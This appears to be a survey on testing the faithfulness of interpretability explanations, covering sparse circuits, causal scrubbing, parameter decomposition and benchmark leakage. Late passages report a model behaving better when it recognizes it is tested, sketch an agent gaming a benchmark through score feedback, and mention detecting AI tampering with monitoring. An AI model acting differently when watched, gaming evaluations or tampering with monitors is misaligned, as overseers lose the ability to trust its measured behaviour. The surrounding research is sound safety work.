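Drori (2026), in the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale. The models had two layers and were trained on simple English stories. Their sparse versions had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The first task was to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she" rather than "he". The second was a simplified version of indirect object identification that used pronouns in place of names, and the third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

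The main result held up fairly well. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The sparse circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits accurately described the models.

In the first test, Drori replaced the right answers in the pronoun task with nonsense. The required next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%.

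The model can't reasonably be said to have a mechanism for this task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things. The model distinguishes male from female names, so the mask only has to connect that distinction to two arbitrary words. An objective that compared the circuit with the full model could not have rewarded this behaviour, because the full model doesn't continue sentences this way.

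The real pronoun task took only about 10 nodes, so circuit size does contain some information about what the model has learned. Comparing it with the nonsense task, which serves as a null model, suggests that a 10-node circuit is better evidence than a 30-node one for a task of this difficulty. This comparison has to be repeated for each task and model, because a harder task may need 30 nodes even when the circuit is genuine.

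### Lost attention and changed roles

The circuit for the real pronoun task also misrepresented how the model works. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where this head attends, so in the circuit it attends equally to every word. The circuit still gets the right answer because the nodes that carry information through the head are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model collects gender information from the whole sentence, when it actually attends to the name.

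Other nodes have different roles in the circuit than in the original model. One node in a circuit for the simplified indirect-object task is negative on female names and near zero otherwise, but in the original model it is positive on male names and near zero otherwise. Another node in the circuit detects the first person's gender and directly affects the choice between "him" and "her". In the original model, its activation on the last word doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have that role. A node in the punctuation circuit is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't distinguish questions from other sentences.

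This happens because ablation changes the inputs of the nodes that remain. Once most of a node's inputs are constant, its activation depends on the few that still vary, and these can follow a pattern that the full set of inputs would obscure. The label a researcher gives the node may then be correct for the pruned network but false for the model. Researchers can easily catch this by comparing each node's activations before and after pruning, which does not require knowing the true mechanism.

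### Two rules that agree on the pruning data

The last of Drori's tests concerned new inputs. In the simplified indirect-object task, a typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the right continuation is "him". In the data for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed in either of two ways:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
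- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The largest model Drori tested this way gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they matched, so it must rely mainly on the first rule.

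Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits, including most of those that got the pronoun wrong, gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, as a circuit that had learned only the second rule would. Others did much better, so circuits with nearly the same score on the pruning data made opposite predictions about new prompts.

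Pruning to match the full model's output instead of the right answer would not have fixed this, because the two rules give the same output on all the prompts in the pruning data. Adding same-gender prompts would have, but a researcher has to think of them first. That is fairly easy for a task with two names and two pronouns, but it would be much harder for a behaviour like refusing a dangerous request, where nobody could list all the rules that agree on a given set of examples.

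The model may partly use the second rule. It was somewhat less accurate on same-gender prompts, possibly because some of its nodes follow that rule and the rest usually outweigh them. If so, pruning found a minor part of the mechanism, which was then mistaken for the whole. Drori's results don't settle this, but they include an effect that could make a minor part look sufficient.

### How normalization amplifies a weak signal

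Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, layer normalization divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. This normally keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but in a pruned network it can make a weak signal strong.

Suppose many nodes in the full model together contribute 10 units toward the right answer, and the stream has an overall size of 100. After the division, the signal is 10/100 = 0.1. Suppose a circuit keeps nodes that contribute only 2 of those 10 units, and the size of the stream drops to 10 because most of what the model normally writes there is missing. The signal after the division is then 2/10 = 0.2, so the circuit has twice the effect on the answer with a fifth of the original contribution.

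Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in pruned models, then removed the amplification by reusing the original model's divisors in the circuit. In the example, the signal would then be 2/100 = 0.02, and the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the same loss. The circuits did become much larger, so part of their original compactness came from the rescaling.

Freezing the divisors had mixed effects on new prompts. In the larger of two models, circuits found with frozen divisors did better on same-gender prompts than ordinary circuits, as expected if amplification had favored the second rule. In the smaller model they did worse, which surprised Drori. Part of the explanation could be that Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs. An unlucky choice would have affected every run, so the 100 results are not fully independent.

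Gao and colleagues' models also divide the residual stream by its size, which can amplify a circuit's weak preference. Fitting the scale of the logits afterwards can amplify it too. Replacing pruned activations with their averages probably preserves more of the stream's size than replacing them with zeros, so the division may amplify less in their circuits, but nobody seems to have measured this.

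### How far the replication reaches

The most important difference between the two studies is how they ablated nodes. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, while Drori set them to zero. Drori was aware of the danger of optimizing for the score, but still switched to zeros early on because they usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes.

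A commenter on Drori's post was surprised by this, because averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their own experiments. The disagreement makes it harder to predict whether the failures would recur if someone repeated the tests with averages. Some should recur. The two pronoun rules would still agree on the pruning data, and fixing the nodes that control a head's attention at their average values would also flatten that attention, since those nodes would then have the same values for every word. The failure on the nonsense task is less certain to recur, because it depends on how many useful accidents the search can find.

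The models are also tiny, with two layers, whereas Gao and colleagues used eight in most experiments. The detailed examples come from a handful of circuits, so they show that pruning can return a small, readable and wrong circuit, but not how often it does. Drori also tried a more systematic measure of faithfulness, checking how many of the model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly, but Drori did not put much weight on this result, because many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no obvious meaning and may only have kept the network in its normal range.

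Another commenter objected to the comparison with random networks. Anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, the commenter argued, but looking at a screw can still tell you something about its purpose. The point holds for screws, but a circuit researcher wants to know what a part does in the model it came from, and Drori's examples include parts that did something different there.

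Drori says that none of this counts against sparse training itself. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out, sparse weights guarantee that few parts of a model interact, even if a pruning method describes the model badly. But the comparison of circuit sizes is uncertain. If sparse and dense models have the same shortcuts, the sixteen-fold difference may still reflect a real difference in how tangled the models are. If sparse models have more shortcuts, some of the difference comes from the pruning. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, pruning with it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

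Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a full reply. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still describes pruning as a way to isolate the part of the model responsible for a task. Bushnaq and colleagues are more sceptical. In a LessWrong post about their method, they write that testing damaging combinations of removals mattered for finding the nodes a model really uses, and that this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. They are promoting an alternative, but the cancellation example illustrates the same concern.

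### Later work on sparse models

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M as an ordinary dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the paper's checks in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This result supports sparse training, and it doesn't depend on a mask that keeps some nodes and removes the rest. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so even an account of every weight would not explain how the weights combine to produce a particular behaviour.

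Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, but only 8 neurons per layer can be active on any word. They searched for circuits one prompt at a time. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit, keeping several promising candidate circuits at each step. They needed 11 neurons to reach 95% of the original probability with every other MLP neuron set to zero. On 15 more prompts, 14 circuits reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

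This test is weaker than Gao and colleagues' in one respect, because the search and the score use the same single prompt. The circuit has to reproduce only one number, and lucky combinations are most common in that case. On a ten-word prompt, at most about 400 MLP neurons are active, which allows almost 10²¹ different sets of 11. The search tries only a tiny fraction of these and starts from neurons that matter individually, which should make it less prone to exploit cancellation than a learned mask. Setting the 11 neurons to zero reduced the probability of "eat" to about a fifth of its original value, so they matter to the full model too.

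The researchers also forced a neuron that seemed to represent hunger to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs like "spin" and "wonder" rose. This test is more informative than another faithfulness score because it checks what a particular neuron is supposed to mean. But neurons in this model are never negative in normal operation, so the result shows that the neuron can push the model away from verbs about eating, and is weaker evidence of how much it contributes when Jack is actually hungry.

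## Testing an explanation with evidence the search did not use

Drori's same-gender sentences were an external test because the search had never used them, and they exposed many wrong circuits. Some external tests are more independent of the search than others. For example, new sentences from the same template can't reveal an error caused by the template or the ablation.

### Five tests of an invented circuit

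Suppose a language model is given two prices, such as "£41 and £87", and names the higher one. A researcher searches for the circuit that does this, using only pairs with different tens digits. The search finds a circuit with a faithfulness score of 98% when the activations of everything outside it are replaced with their averages. This circuit compares only the tens digits. When the tens digits are equal, the model compares the units digits, using components that the search left out.

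The test closest to the search uses new inputs of the same kind. The circuit again scores 98% on 1,000 new pairs with different tens digits. This rules out the possibilities that the first score was luck or that the circuit memorized particular prices. The test can't reveal the components missing from the circuit, because the tens digits alone determine the answer for every pair.

Testing a circuit on a new kind of input can reveal that its rule agrees with the model's only on the search data. For example, on pairs like "£84 and £87", the model still names the higher price, but the circuit does so only half the time. This test works only if somebody thinks of the right inputs.

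Suppose the researcher now adds equal-tens pairs to the search and gets a larger circuit that passes on both kinds of pair. It still omits two components that push the answer in opposite directions by 2 units each. Ablating both changes nothing, although ablating either one alone would. The researcher can expose them by restoring each component outside the circuit independently with probability one half, instead of ablating them all. In half of the trials, only one of the two is present, and the output shifts by 2.

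An intervention can also be too crude to be informative. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* compared subcircuits of a small network with the full model after pushing a node far outside its normal range. Most subcircuits passed, probably because the network's activation function is nearly flat at extreme values, so they all ended up in the same state.

A circuit that passes all these tests may have the right components, but the researcher could still be wrong about what they do. The researcher can check this by stating a prediction in advance. If a component holds the tens digit of the first price, then replacing its activation on "£41 and £87" with its activation on "£91 and £87" should make the full model treat the first price as the higher one and answer "£41". Few other accounts of the component would lead anyone to expect this wrong answer, so a success is strong evidence. Gao and colleagues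 used this kind of test when they predicted that long nested lists would make their model close too few brackets. Such a test can't distinguish between accounts that lead to the same prediction, and it doesn't check components that aren't involved in it.

The test furthest from the search's own evidence evaluates the search method instead of the circuit it found. Researchers run the method on models built with a known mechanism and count its mistakes. A compiled model's mechanism is known exactly, but its weights don't come from training. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits. The training rewards a network if swapping internal states between inputs changes its output as it would in the chosen algorithm, and if the parts outside the intended circuit don't affect the output.

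This test catches methods that go wrong even when a clear answer exists. But for a trained model, the known answer is only as reliable as the swaps used in training, because the network could match on those swaps while also carrying the information another way. Built models may also be unusually tidy, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on an ordinary language model. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only the hard-coded circuits met all the strict criteria.

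### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) combines many interventions in one test. A researcher first states a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute which quantities. The procedure then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose each input consists of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D combines their results, and the third number and component C don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure may replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It may also change the second and third numbers that A receives, and it may take C's activation from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, chooses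 the replacements at random, and makes them all at once.

The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, and two other claims described how those heads get it. Testing the first claim with one of the other two recovered 88% of the model's performance, and testing it with the other recovered 84%. Testing all three together recovered 72%. The full test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

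They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer model. That account recovered only 35%. When they revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other paths, it recovered 86%.

A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so its mistakes have more chances to lower the score. The fall from 88% to 72% therefore doesn't mean that the three claims are worse than two. The score is also a poor objective by itself, because the hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements and gets 100%. A search would also have to reward specific claims, and somebody would have to decide how much loss of performance to accept for a more specific claim.

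Even a specific hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing when it is wrong. If all the questions in a dataset are also short, the method can't distinguish a detector for questions from a detector for short sentences. A hypothesis may also score well because it leaves out parts that hurt performance, or because scrubbing removes harmful noise. For example, if two components each add +1 or −1 and always agree, their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. When scrubbing takes their activations from different inputs, the variance falls to 2. The network may then perform better than it should, which makes a hypothesis that ignores the correlation look more accurate. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis, choosing the ones that change the result most.

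One commenter on the post worried that the method's standard for a legitimate circuit is too strict. Another pointed out that the method visits a component once for every path to the output, and its developers confirmed that the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A few months later, one of the developers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. An explanation that scores 50% could be mostly right but lack minor factors, or it could be basically wrong.

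Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, came to doubt that anyone can find very faithful explanations of models larger than toys, and wrote that causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks others avoided the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. The method has had some success on toy models. One researcher found that an earlier account of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. Testing more networks with known mechanisms would help researchers interpret the scores, because they could see how well a correct explanation scores and how far the score falls when they remove part of that explanation.

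### Unit tests for circuits

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of behaviour at a time. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adapts the idea to circuits and features. The usual evidence for a circuit is that intervening on it changes the target behaviour, but an intervention that disrupts many things at once would do that too. The paper therefore proposes four checks. For a circuit that supposedly recognizes negative film reviews, they could look like this:

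- Nuisance rewrites: "the film was terrible" becomes "what a terrible film". The circuit should have the same effect, because the meaning is the same.
- Matched negatives: "the film was not terrible" contains the same key word but isn't clearly negative. The circuit should not treat it as a negative review.
- Off-target damage: intervening on the circuit should leave unrelated abilities, such as grammar, intact.
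- Cheap baselines: the circuit should do better than a simple alternative of the same size, such as the neurons that respond most to the word "terrible".

A circuit that detected only this word would pass the ordinary test, since ablating the circuit would change the model's answer on many negative reviews. It would fail on the matched negatives and wouldn't beat the baseline. The baseline has much the same purpose as the null models researchers use for SAEs.

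The result of the third check depends on the strength of the intervention. Suppose a strong intervention on one circuit reduces the target behaviour by 80 points and other abilities by 40, while an intervention on a second circuit reduces them by 60 and 5. The first has the larger effect, but at equal damage to other abilities it might reduce the target behaviour less than the second. The paper recommends plotting target effect against damage at many strengths, and calls the resulting curve a specificity frontier. Plotting the full curve also prevents a researcher from reporting only the strength that gives the best result.

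The evidence so far is a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact relative of GPT-2. In both, looking only at the target behaviour could miss interventions that depended on particular words or mishandled negation. The checks can therefore find real faults, but a small pilot can't show how common those faults are. The paper presents its protocol as a way to refute claims, not to discover circuits. The protocol is also better at catching circuits that are too broad than circuits that are incomplete. A circuit could pass all four checks and still be only one of several routes by which the model recognizes a bad review.

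### Training against random and adversarial ablations

The tests described so far are run after the search, but researchers can also build a demanding test into the search itself, as in parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights into pieces and uses only a few of them on any given input. A first version in 2025 estimated the importance of each piece from gradients, and a second version later that year ablated pieces at random. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added ablations that an adversary chooses, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

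VPD approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another, u. For each input, a second network predicts the importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

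where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 may be absent, present or anything in between, and the network's output should stay the same in every case. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the original output, plus penalties that keep the number of important subcomponents small and discourage any of them from being important too often.

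If r were always 0, a worthless decomposition could pass. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. These components amount to a lookup table. The output is perfect when all the other components are removed, but when parts of them are present, they interfere. Varying r therefore rules out this decomposition, as well as pairs of components that cancel each other out.

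Random values of r can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. With r drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their total effect averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.29. An adversary can shift the output by 5 by keeping the 50 that raise it and removing the rest. Random draws would practically never produce this combination. VPD therefore also searches for damaging values of r by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them to increase the divergence.

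This example also shows why the adversary needs limits. In a network that stores more circuits than it has neurons, each inactive circuit contributes a little noise. The noise normally averages out, so it would be reasonable to call those circuits unimportant for the input in question. But an unrestricted adversary can add up all the noise that points in one direction, so training would have to count nearly everything as important.

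When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. Noise that causes an upward shift on one text may cause a downward shift on another, so values tuned to one text have little effect on average. If the signs in the example were random and unrelated across 128 texts, the largest average shift would be only about 0.35 instead of 5. The test would still expose a flaw that affects many texts in the same way. During training, the adversary has separate values of r for each position in the batch, but it keeps them as new texts arrive, which also makes it hard to tune them to any one text.

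### Does the stronger objective help?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They began with 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. With only the important subcomponents in place, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

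When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, an adversary could later find ablations that made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD did better, but its divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longest search found combinations of ablations that made the output far worse than a uniform guess. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't want complete robustness and can't say how much is enough.

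Once the adversary is part of training, resistance to it is no longer external evidence. The training adversary is also weak, with only three updates per batch, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that training might trap it where it can't find the damaging ablations. They therefore evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that starts from scratch and takes more steps. This test is harder but of the same kind, so a decomposition could pass it and still behave differently from the model on a new kind of text, or a researcher could label its subcomponents incorrectly.

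The reply is that a harder target excludes many false explanations that would otherwise get top scores. With complete ablation, a decomposition has to be right for just one setting of r, while with random and adversarial ablation it has to be right for a whole range of settings. A comparison with transcoders offers some support for this. VPD initially reproduced the model's output better for a given number of active parts, but it had an advantage because it was trained on that output. When the researchers trained and evaluated all the methods on a range of objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared. However, the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on, and VPD did not.

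Bushnaq and colleagues also deliberately leave some scores out of the objective. One measures the output when each subcomponent is multiplied by its importance. They say that training on this score could easily make it almost perfect, but that it would then provide no evidence of whether the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

One of causal scrubbing's developers similarly suggested using the causal scrubbing score to find explanations, then judging them by whether they help people tell apart the mechanisms a model uses or construct inputs that fool it. Language models are a precedent, since their developers train them to predict text but judge them largely by what they can do. This seems to me a sound principle of test design, but it requires a good second test, and researchers will need a third if they start optimizing explanations against the second.

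Evidence from larger models is less favourable to VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their method on one weight matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model received four passages that activate a component and one that activates a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Chance accuracy is 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while their method scored between 0.57 and 0.68. In another test, they removed the components most closely tied to a chosen SAE latent and measured how well the effect stayed confined to that latent. VPD's components did no better than random ones. The ablation objectives had mixed effects on VPD, and adding them to a transcoder-based method generally made it worse.

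Cao and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, and VPD needs a lot of tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed all the layers of their model together rather than a single matrix. The odd-one-out test measures how recognizable a component is, but a recognizable component can still misdescribe the network. The editing test is harder to dismiss, because a component that does a distinct job should be easier to remove cleanly than a random one. Training against ablations has therefore shown some benefit in a small model, but it is unclear whether large models would benefit too.

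### How reuse wears out a test

A test stops being external when researchers use its results to decide what to try next. If the researcher with the price circuit changes the search settings until the circuit passes on equal-tens pairs, those pairs become part of the search, even if no program trained on them.

The tasks in a public benchmark become less independent as tests with every method that people develop on them. MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has four tasks, five models, and public leaderboards for methods that find circuits and methods that find where a network stores a particular variable. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic, were already popular with researchers. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, multiple-choice questions and science questions, because nobody had studied them in this way, so existing methods could not have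 been tuned to them.

MIB's private test set helps, but scores still reveal information about the hidden answers. Imagine a benchmark with 1,000 components, half of which belong to a known circuit. An automated agent submits 100 lists that label each component by coin flip, and the benchmark returns only the percentage of correct labels. The best list will probably score about 54%. If the agent reverses every list that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote for each component, the vote will be right about 60% of the time. With 1,000 lists, it will be right about 79% of the time, although the agent has never examined the network. On a new network, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

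Honest researchers exploit the same leak when they keep every change that raises a score and drop every change that lowers it, though more slowly than someone who submits coin flips. Automation speeds this up. Gao and colleagues already let a program tune their pruning settings, and an AI agent that redesigns the method between runs could try far more variations. Benchmark organizers can limit the number of submissions, or report a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. Researchers can also save one test for a single final use and report how many versions they tried before it.

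Testing on new prompts only partly fixes the problem, because a method that happens to suit the benchmark's ablation will keep its advantage on them. It also does not help when a language model can reproduce the published circuit from memory, as GPT-5 can for indirect object identification.

### Judging explanations by practical tasks

In 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would start from an ultimate goal, such as making sure advanced AI turns out well, choose a task on current models that should track progress towards it, and judge a method by whether it helps with that task. Part of the argument is that researchers can lower the reconstruction error without learning what the remaining error means.

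In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, but it seemed to recognize that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something useful without a full account of the mechanism. Shlegeris recommends judging interpretability methods by practical results, such as whether they can detect that an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to monitor it.

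Practical tasks are valuable as external tests because they have little in common with reconstruction error or faithfulness. An explanation that scores well only because it suits a particular ablation is unlikely to help catch tampering. But the tasks are proxies too, so Goodhart's law also applies to them. The proposal acknowledges this and advises researchers to look for weaknesses in their own tasks and replace those that stop tracking the goal. It is hard to notice when a task has stopped tracking the goal, because the goal concerns future systems that nobody can test yet. Chanin's audit of practical tests for SAEs shows that the problem already occurs.

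In the Claude example, subtracting a direction might make the model misbehave simply by disrupting it, so the higher rate of misbehaviour isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Subtracting random directions of the same size helps control for this. If researchers kept adjusting the direction to get the highest rate of misbehaviour, they would increasingly select for directions that disrupt the model.

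A method that explains nothing can also succeed at a practical task. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that seemed devoted to emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would continue ":" with "o". They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a model's weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA produced the intended change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, it still did better on the text around the emoticons, but not across the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they picked a favourable case.

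LoRA outperformed the manual edit when it had enough data. The manual edit was still an informative test of the explanation, because the researchers used the subcomponent's supposed role to decide what to change, and the model's output changed accordingly. Success at a practical task is good evidence about a mechanism only if someone with the wrong explanation, or none, would probably have failed.
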